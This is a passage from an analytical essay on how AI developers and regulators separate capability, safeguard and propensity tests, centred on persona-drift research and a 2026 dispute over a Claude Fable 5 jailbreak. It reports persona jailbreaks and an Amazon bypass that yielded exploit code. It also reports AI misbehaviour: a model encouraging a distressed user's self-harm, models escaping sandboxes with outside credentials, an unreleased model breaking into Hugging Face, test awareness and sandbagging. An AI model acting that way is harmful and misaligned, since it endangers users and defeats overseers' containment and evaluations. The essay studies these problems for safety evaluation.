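*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which the critic mentioned to Andréoletti, offers a way to check whether the usual persona was the one answering. The researchers had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations during the answers to get one point for each role, and did the same for the models' default assistant.

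The points differed most along a line running from fantastical characters to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end of this line but nearer the middle of the other main lines of variation. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average for all the roles the models had fully adopted. The position of a reply's activations along this axis indicates how assistant-like the reply is.

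They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing conversations kept the models close to the assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them steadily away from it. The messages that caused the most drift pressed the model to reflect on itself, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

Some of the drift led to harm without any attacker. In one simulated conversation, a user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model encouraged it. Persona jailbreaks caused harm much more reliably. They succeeded 65–89% of the time, while the same kind of question asked plainly got a harmful answer 0.5–4.5% of the time.

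To test whether the position on the axis contributed to the harm, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading at roughly the level of a typical assistant reply and raised any lower reading to that minimum. In the two models they tested this way, harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. With this minimum in place, the model in the distressed user's conversation recognised the distress.

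This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the position changed the behaviour. But a large share of the harmful answers remained. A jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. The researchers also chose the minimum by comparing many settings on these prompts, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller. They tested only persona jailbreaks, so the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks that use translation or nonsense suffixes.

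A model's distance from its assistant persona only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. The models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a reply's position relative to the assistant was moderately correlated with how often the model then answered harmful questions (r = 0.39–0.52), which accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation.

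A new persona also does not always last. In one conversation, a user jailbroke Qwen 3 32B by telling it to act as a broker of inside information. It gave unethical advice at first, but ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back towards its assistant persona. When the user then asked about a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns.

The axis may combine more than one distinction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, suggests that a model may separate the assistant from a role partly the same way it separates the assistant from a story. A low reading might then mean that the model is writing fiction, as in the stop sign example, rather than that a different character with its own values has taken over.

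It is also unclear how far the drift results extend to current products. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 frontier models from ten organisations and found drift in long coding sessions, whereas Lu and colleagues had found little in short ones. It judged drift by the models' behaviour, mostly their tone and how they described themselves, so it doesn't show whether the models moved along the same axis internally.

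### Reading the results as evidence about character

These measurements make some of the comparisons with people more precise:

| What changes | Closest human comparison | What the harmful answer would show | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm signal is lost | Someone who was deceived or didn't understand | The model failed to recognise the harm; the answer shows little about how it treats harm it does recognise | Some persuasion, requests disguised as code, the weakest languages |
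| The harm signal stays but refusal is suppressed | Someone whose restraint failed | The model's refusal gives way even when it registers harm | Many suffixes and templates |
| The persona shifts | An actor playing a part | The assistant's values did not produce the answer, but they also failed to stay in control | Persona jailbreaks, some emotional or philosophical conversations |

A jailbreak can belong in more than one row. A persona template may both suppress refusal and move the model away from the assistant, but the two readings may partly measure the same change. Testers would need to take all three readings on the same prompts to find out. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) covers part of this. It traces harm recognition and refusal in role-play jailbreaks and identifies internal states where an intervention changes the model's behaviour.

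The middle row is the worst for the model, but the comparison with failed restraint assumes that the harm signal normally restrains it. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama 3, where strengthening the harm signal made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests. The effect was much weaker in the other two models, whose harm signal may be easy for researchers to read but have little influence on refusal.

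Most of these readings come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2023. Lu and colleagues used larger models, but these were not frontier models and did not use step-by-step reasoning. A reasoning model can reconsider a request at length before it answers, so a harm signal that comes too late in a small chat model might come early enough in a reasoning model.

None of these studies locates a goal. Each found its direction by comparing examples researchers had already sorted, such as harmful and harmless requests or the assistant and other roles. Finding a harmful goal this way would require examples of the model pursuing that goal and not pursuing it, which nobody has for a model whose goals are unknown. The results in any row of the table could come from a model with a concealed goal or from one with no goal at all.

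## How developers and regulators separate the two kinds of test

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though no study of model internals has yet located a goal in one. They use three kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. Testers give the model as much help as they can, often using a helpful-only version so that refusals don't hide what it knows. A safeguard evaluation measures how easily an attacker could reach that ability, so testers put the defences back and try to get past them. A propensity evaluation, which many developers call an alignment assessment, measures how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Testers put the model in ordinary or tempting situations and record what it does.

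Jailbreaks are usually part of the safeguard evaluation. If one succeeds, the testers learn that the safeguards failed to block one way of getting at the ability. They should already know from the capability evaluation how much the ability matters, and they need other tests to learn what the model does without being asked.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 make the difference easy to see because they have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), which reports on their testing. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos and offers direct access only to vetted people and organisations. If Fable blocks a virology question and Mythos answers it, the difference lies in the safeguards.

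Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic supplies an answer from an older model. That answer is therefore no evidence of what Fable was inclined to write.

### Claude Opus 5.5 in all three tests

Anthropic tests its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for the catastrophic risks they may pose. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of novel weapons.

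Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every test Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that it could develop novel forms of attack. In one of these tests, which covered multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and the small Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

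The safeguard tests measured whether people could access these skills. Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate critical. It still chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for now, while it works to reduce false alarms. Such findings depend on how long and how skilfully the testers searched, and one new attack can overturn them.

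Anthropic's main propensity test for Claude Opus 5.5 was an automated behavioural audit, which ran the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any so far and is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside the limits it has been given. Anthropic kept its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low".

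Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. Of the models compared, it had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests and the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work. Haiku 5.5, which is much worse at hacking, refused a larger share of malicious computer-use requests than Opus 5.5 did. Ranking the models' alignment by refusal rate would therefore put Opus 5.5 near the bottom, even though it ranked at the top in the audit.

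A test of whether models break out of their surroundings separates capability from propensity more clearly. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security lists the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

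| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Opus 5.5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.1, so a lack of skill can't explain why it crossed the boundary about a sixth as often. It seems to be less inclined to do so. The scenarios resemble those of *PropensityBench*, where the permitted route always fails, so the percentages don't measure how often either model would cross the boundary in ordinary work.

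The result for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and interpretability research.

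### What triggers a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The decision depends mainly on what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each. To determine a model's level, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses and tries to estimate the most an attacker could extract.

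OpenAI took a cautious approach with its Astra model, acting before it had confirmed that the model had critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the critical rating after more tests. By "critical", OpenAI meant that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The rating describes an ability, so a model with no inclination to attack anything would get the same one.

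The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines even its misalignment threshold by a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model can therefore reach that threshold without ever having misbehaved.

| Framework | What triggers a threshold | Where jailbreaks matter | What propensity can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make weapons or to speed up AI research | Tests of the safeguards around a dangerous ability | A separate rating of misalignment risk |
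| OpenAI | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Tests of the safeguards against malicious users | Whether the safeguards against a misaligned model are strong enough |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research, or to evade oversight | The argument that safeguards make release acceptable | Possibly that argument, but not the threshold |

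A jailbreak doesn't trigger a threshold in any of these frameworks. If testers break a model's safeguards, the developer has a minor problem when the model is below the threshold, but loses part of its justification for releasing the model when it is above.

OpenAI's framework may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August, after an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version yet. Its list of safety posts, *Safety*, includes an updated specification of how its models should behave among the entries for October and early November, but no new Preparedness Framework. The company was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI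 launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Critics have focused on how the frameworks define their thresholds and how much protection they require. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects to a change in version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy. A model used to meet the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help people who want to make them, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce world-class experts. He calls this a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and he complains that Anthropic's system card presented the change as a clarification.

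thezvi's objection applies to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 partly because its failures limit its ability to replace such experts. Anthropic argues that a shortage of expert talent limits the development of novel weapons. thezvi doubts that expertise is the only bottleneck, or that a novel pathogen requires it. If some other kind of help matters as much, a model could provide it and stay below the threshold.

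*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, credits the framework with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It adds that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters for jailbreaks because no current model resists all of them. Without a stated level of assurance, a company could call a safeguard sufficient whether it takes ten minutes or seven hours to break.

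### Why thresholds assume the worst about inclination

The frameworks leave inclination out of the thresholds for misuse because an attacker chooses the inputs and can keep trying. Roughly,

expected harm from misuse = attempts × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × harm per success.

The model's tendency to refuse is part of the middle factor, along with filters and account monitoring. Suppose that these stop 999 attempts in 1,000 and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times then succeeds at least once with probability

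1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 5,000 attempts the figure is over 99%. A strong inclination to refuse mostly delays an attacker, which is valuable if the developer uses the time to catch them. But how bad the outcome could be depends on the harm per success, which only a capability evaluation can estimate.

A developer also can't count on the inclination lasting, since a thief who stole the weights could probably train it away.

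For misalignment the sum is different:

expected harm from misalignment = opportunities × chance that the model takes one unprompted × chance that controls fail × harm per success.

Here the model's own tendency is a separate factor in the risk. If a model would sabotage its work at one opportunity in 1,000 and has 50 opportunities, the chance that it does so at least once is about 5%. Nobody is searching for an input that triggers the sabotage, so reducing the tendency reduces the risk, as long as the tests measured the tendency correctly.

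OpenAI learned in August that it had underestimated what one of its models could do. Constantin reports that, because of this mistake, the company hadn't been monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now runs classifiers on the activations of its most capable models during reinforcement learning. The classifiers check every token, are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and require about 20% more computing. OpenAI chooses which models to monitor this way by how capable they are, whether or not they have shown any sign of bad intentions.

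The separation isn't complete, because even a capability evaluation that assumes the worst about how people will use a model depends on the model doing its best in the test. A model that deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would appear to be below a threshold. Removing refusal training wouldn't necessarily help, since a model could hide an ability without ever refusing. Anthropic checks for sandbagging as part of its alignment assessment, and its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found none.

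### When good behaviour counts as a reason for safety

Developers accept low propensity as a reason to consider a model safe when the danger is that the model will act on its own. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage if the company were wrong.

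The claim about covert capabilities matters here because a clean record is weak evidence of good inclinations if the model can hide what it is doing. A careful dishonest model would then have about the same record as an honest one, so the case for good inclinations rests partly on a judgement about the model's ability to hide its actions.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the training that these models received, and the alignment assessment. By Anthropic's own account, each reason alone supports no more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start even and each reason divides them by three. Four independent reasons would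 reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four depend on the models not recognising tests, and the models do recognise them, the reasons could fail together. The report lists this kind of awareness among its limitations.

Anthropic argues that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts has low expected harm, not that it is unlikely. This more modest claim is sensible, because jailbreaks have repeatedly shown that a model's behaviour can change completely with its context.

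Propensity evidence has already changed a rating. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 recorded that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September the rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, even though Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the behavioural audit. The rating stayed at "low" when Opus 5.5 later got the best audit scores of any model. In these few cases, misbehaviour outside the planned tests affected the rating more than good audit results did, which seems right if models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

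OpenAI likewise bases its case on containment and monitoring as well as good behaviour. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, then testing their alignment and watching them closely when staff begin to use them. In this scheme, a model acting badly by itself is a concern from the first training run, but misuse by outsiders, including jailbreaks by customers, becomes a main concern only when OpenAI releases the model to the public.

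### Refusal as a safeguard and as alignment

Refusal training is hard to classify because it may produce two kinds of behavior that OpenAI's framework lists separately. The framework counts a model's refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks as a safeguard against malicious users. It lists evidence that the model applies human values or reliably follows instructions under safeguards against a misaligned model.

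Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 has a similar overlap. The company reports on harmful requests in a chapter about safeguards and harmlessness, on malicious requests to agents in a chapter about agentic safety, and on "cooperation with misuse" in the alignment assessment. All three concern how the model treats a user who wants to do harm. Anthropic also uses the word "safeguards" in two senses. It describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, and a few lines later describes Mythos 5.1 the same way. But Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while a helpful-only model would rarely refuse them. In the second case, "safeguards" must therefore mean only the filters around the model, not what it learned in training.

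A filter is easy to classify as a safeguard because it acts on the model's inputs and outputs from outside. Refusal training is harder to classify because it gives the model a propensity to refuse, which the developer then uses as a safeguard. Whether a test of refusal training measures the propensity or the safeguard depends on how testers choose the inputs. Sending plain harmful requests and counting the refusals measures how the model tends to respond, while rewording the requests until one works measures how well the safeguard resists attack.

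A model may respond differently even to plain requests depending on the setting. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests in chat, with nearly the same system prompt as the public product. As a coding agent, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests. The two sets of requests were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if refusals learned in conversation carried over imperfectly to other work. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its public system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Some of the caution users see therefore comes from those instructions and would disappear for a customer who left them out.

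Some findings belong under both headings. Anthropic's alignment assessment found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. This finding describes the model's propensities, but it would also be useful to an attacker planning to make a false claim of authorisation.

This ambiguity could let a developer cite a high refusal rate as evidence of good values, then treat a successful jailbreak as a failure of the safeguards without revising its claim about values. That would be fair only if the developer had limited the claim to ordinary requests from the start. If it had claimed that the model refuses because it cares about the harm, the jailbreak should count against that claim too, unless the jailbreak hid the harm from the model.

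### A model whose weights anyone can download

Safeguard evaluations matter less when a developer publishes the weights, because users can retrain the model and run it without filters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers such a model, a 32-billion-parameter system for writing and reasoning about code. Meta tested the model's capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, and added what it called a preliminary evaluation of propensities.

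Meta argued for releasing Code World Model mainly by comparing it with three open models that anyone could already download. It ran the same tests on all four. On 40 hacking challenges, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved 7, 10 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, and rated it "moderate". Meta could reach this conclusion without assuming anything about whether the model would refuse harmful requests.

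Meta also scored the two kinds of test differently. For the hacking tasks it gave each model ten attempts and counted a success if any of them worked, since a real attacker can try again. For propensities it took the average. The choice makes a large difference. A model that does something in 10% of attempts scores 10% on average, but

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

when one success in ten attempts is enough. For capabilities, Meta also tried several system prompts in each area and reported the best result. For propensities, it used the settings that brought out the best general performance, on the assumption that people would use those in practice.

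In tests of propensity, Code World Model behaved undesirably about as often as most of the open models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so substantially less often. These results don't appear to have affected the rating, which covers only the catastrophic domains in Meta's framework.

The capability scores may be too low, however, because some models described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps. Meta suspected that safety training was the cause. It called some of gpt-oss-120b's replies "soft refusals", which may help explain why that model solved none of the hard challenges. An attacker could train this reluctance away, but Meta didn't test that because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged that a fuller evaluation would include such retraining. This is a serious gap for an open model,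 because O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly undoes safeguards added after pretraining, and one person could retrain the model and share it for everyone else to download.

### Europe's code and the measurement of propensities

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, makes the distinction part of regulation. Its safety and security chapter lists capabilities and propensities as separate groups of sources of serious risk. Propensities include misalignment with human intentions, discriminatory bias and the tendency to hallucinate. A third group covers the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and the amount of human oversight. The Code puts a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed in this third group, so a jailbreak counts as neither a capability nor a propensity.

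The Code requires providers to define their levels of risk in terms of capabilities and allows them to add propensities. Providers must also test how far their safeguards can be bypassed. This is close to what the companies were already doing, and it leaves a provider free to treat a model's inclinations as secondary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for the four risks that the Code singles out: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says that the document explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Capability alone is least informative about loss of control. A model would need the ability to escape human control, but an able model with no tendency to try would be much less dangerous than one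 that tried often.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that an international group of scientists agreed on in 2025, divides the work differently, into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are running. Refusal training belongs mainly to building, and account monitoring belongs mainly to control, so what a company calls its safeguards would fall into two categories. The document sets priorities for researchers and doesn't specify what result should stop a developer from releasing a model.

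Giving propensities more weight would also require better ways to measure them. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "propensity" to "alignment", which they consider more loaded and less flexible. They have published questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power. Each question has a range on a seven-level scale, following the method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues.

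One language model wrote the questions and recorded the intended range for each, and another judged the range without access to the first one's label. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions. On 83.2%, each end of the second model's range was within one level of the first's. This checks the questions and doesn't estimate any model's propensities. Agreement within one level may be good enough to tell a reckless model from a cautious one, but probably not to decide whether a model has moved from "very low" risk to "low". None of the 28 propensities covers refusing harmful requests or resisting attacks, so a developer who wanted to place jailbreaks on the same scale would first have to write questions for those tendencies.

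## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, because of a jailbreak, and the general public could not use the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered, and their dispute led the industry to start working out a common way to rate jailbreaks.

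Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos is less guarded and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

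The government learned of the Amazon report. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

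On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### What each side took the jailbreak to show

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so its reasons are known mainly from press reports and from Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos, so a bypass could seem alarming even if it had produced little so far, because a later one might produce more.

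Anthropic had encouraged this fear by arguing that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

The directive makes more sense as an attempt to control who could use a powerful model than as a remedy for a jailbreak. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Mythos users already had freer access to the abilities in question, so a way round Fable's safeguards was little reason to suspend their access. An attempt to control who could use the model would also explain why Mythos came back first, to selected American organisations.

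Politics may also have influenced the directive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak showed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly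 all new releases.

Neither side claimed that the jailbreak revealed a harmful goal. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He seems to have meant national security rather than the model's values, since the fix Anthropic announced was a new filter around the model.

### The comparison with weaker models

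Anthropic's main evidence came from running the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic named could reproduce the exploit demonstration. One of them was Haiku 4.5, which lost a third of its accuracy when Zhu and colleagues jailbroke it.

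If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, because anyone who wanted that code could have asked a weaker model for it. Anthropic's fix is consistent with this. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws.

But the comparison shows only that these tasks were easy, not that the technique would fail on harder ones. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model capability as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is a model's ability and b is a task's difficulty. Suppose a = 1, and compare a weak model (θ = 1) with a strong one (θ = 5). On an easy task (b = −2), they succeed about 95% and 99.9% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice. On a hard task (b = 4), they succeed about 5% and 73% of the time. To learn whether the jailbreak gave access to Fable's special abilities, testers would have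 to try it on tasks that Haiku 4.5 can't do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published such a test.

Reproducing an exploit may also be easier than coming up with one. Anthropic doesn't say how much information it gave the weaker models, and it doesn't name Haiku 4.5 among the models that could find the vulnerabilities.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

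Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past its classifiers. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within this margin or, in some cases, to an ambiguous request. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, and says nobody had found a universal one.

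The exploit code makes the "minor" label debatable. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, which includes developing exploits as a high-risk activity, well outside the safety margin. Yet the company had earlier described the behaviour in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. These positions are consistent if a simple demonstration that any model could write doesn't count as developing an exploit. In that case, "minor" depends on what other models can do as well as on what Fable did.

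A minor jailbreak of this kind also shows little about the model's inclinations. If a filter wrongly blocks a programmer who wants to fix a bug, and the programmer rewords the request to get through, the model has done nothing that a well-behaved assistant would refuse. A universal jailbreak would be much more serious for Anthropic, but it wouldn't show that the model was inclined to attack anyone, because the attacker would still choose the target.

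### Outside assessments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't seem to have published its own account, so it is hard to know what the researchers tested or what caveats they gave. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the finding is awkward for the government, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive.

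The research organisation FAR.AI produced a more independent result when it estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was unusually well protected. But FAR.AI published the result on 29 July, after the new classifier was in place, so it is weaker evidence about the safeguards that the Amazon researchers bypassed. No outside group seems to have published a check of the comparison with weaker models.

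Anthropic has since made it easier for outsiders to report problems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the company's new programme for Fable 5 markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

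### How to score a jailbreak

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
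- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). They may raise the level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

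Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores then makes sense if the underlying risk is roughly a product,

risk ≈ gain × breadth × ease × discoverability,

because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But a product is zero if any factor is zero, and a sum isn't. The draft deals with the most important case by a separate rule: if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, that is presumably the level it would get. This may be the right answer, but the company wrote the draft just after a dispute in which it had argued for that answer.

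The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a later version in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to the July draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum renamed three of the criteria, grouped all four under severity and likelihood, and scores each from 0 to 3. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

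As an example of the scoring, suppose a security company spends months and a lot of computing time finding a wording that makes a model with safeguards look for flaws in hotel booking software. The model finds some that no other public model can, but misses the hardest ones it would find without safeguards. The wording works on many booking systems but not for any other kind of attack. It usually succeeds within a few attempts, with a little guidance. The table gives plausible scores under the November version, though the intermediate ones are rough judgements.

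| Criterion in July | Name in November | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort | 2 |
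| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Requires great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

The total is 5 out of 12. If an employee posts the wording online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8. If a free model released a year later can find the same flaws, the capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak no longer matters on this scale, whatever its other scores.

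Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today adds nothing, because scanners already detect it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the score can't measure the model alone.

### Leaving the model's goals out

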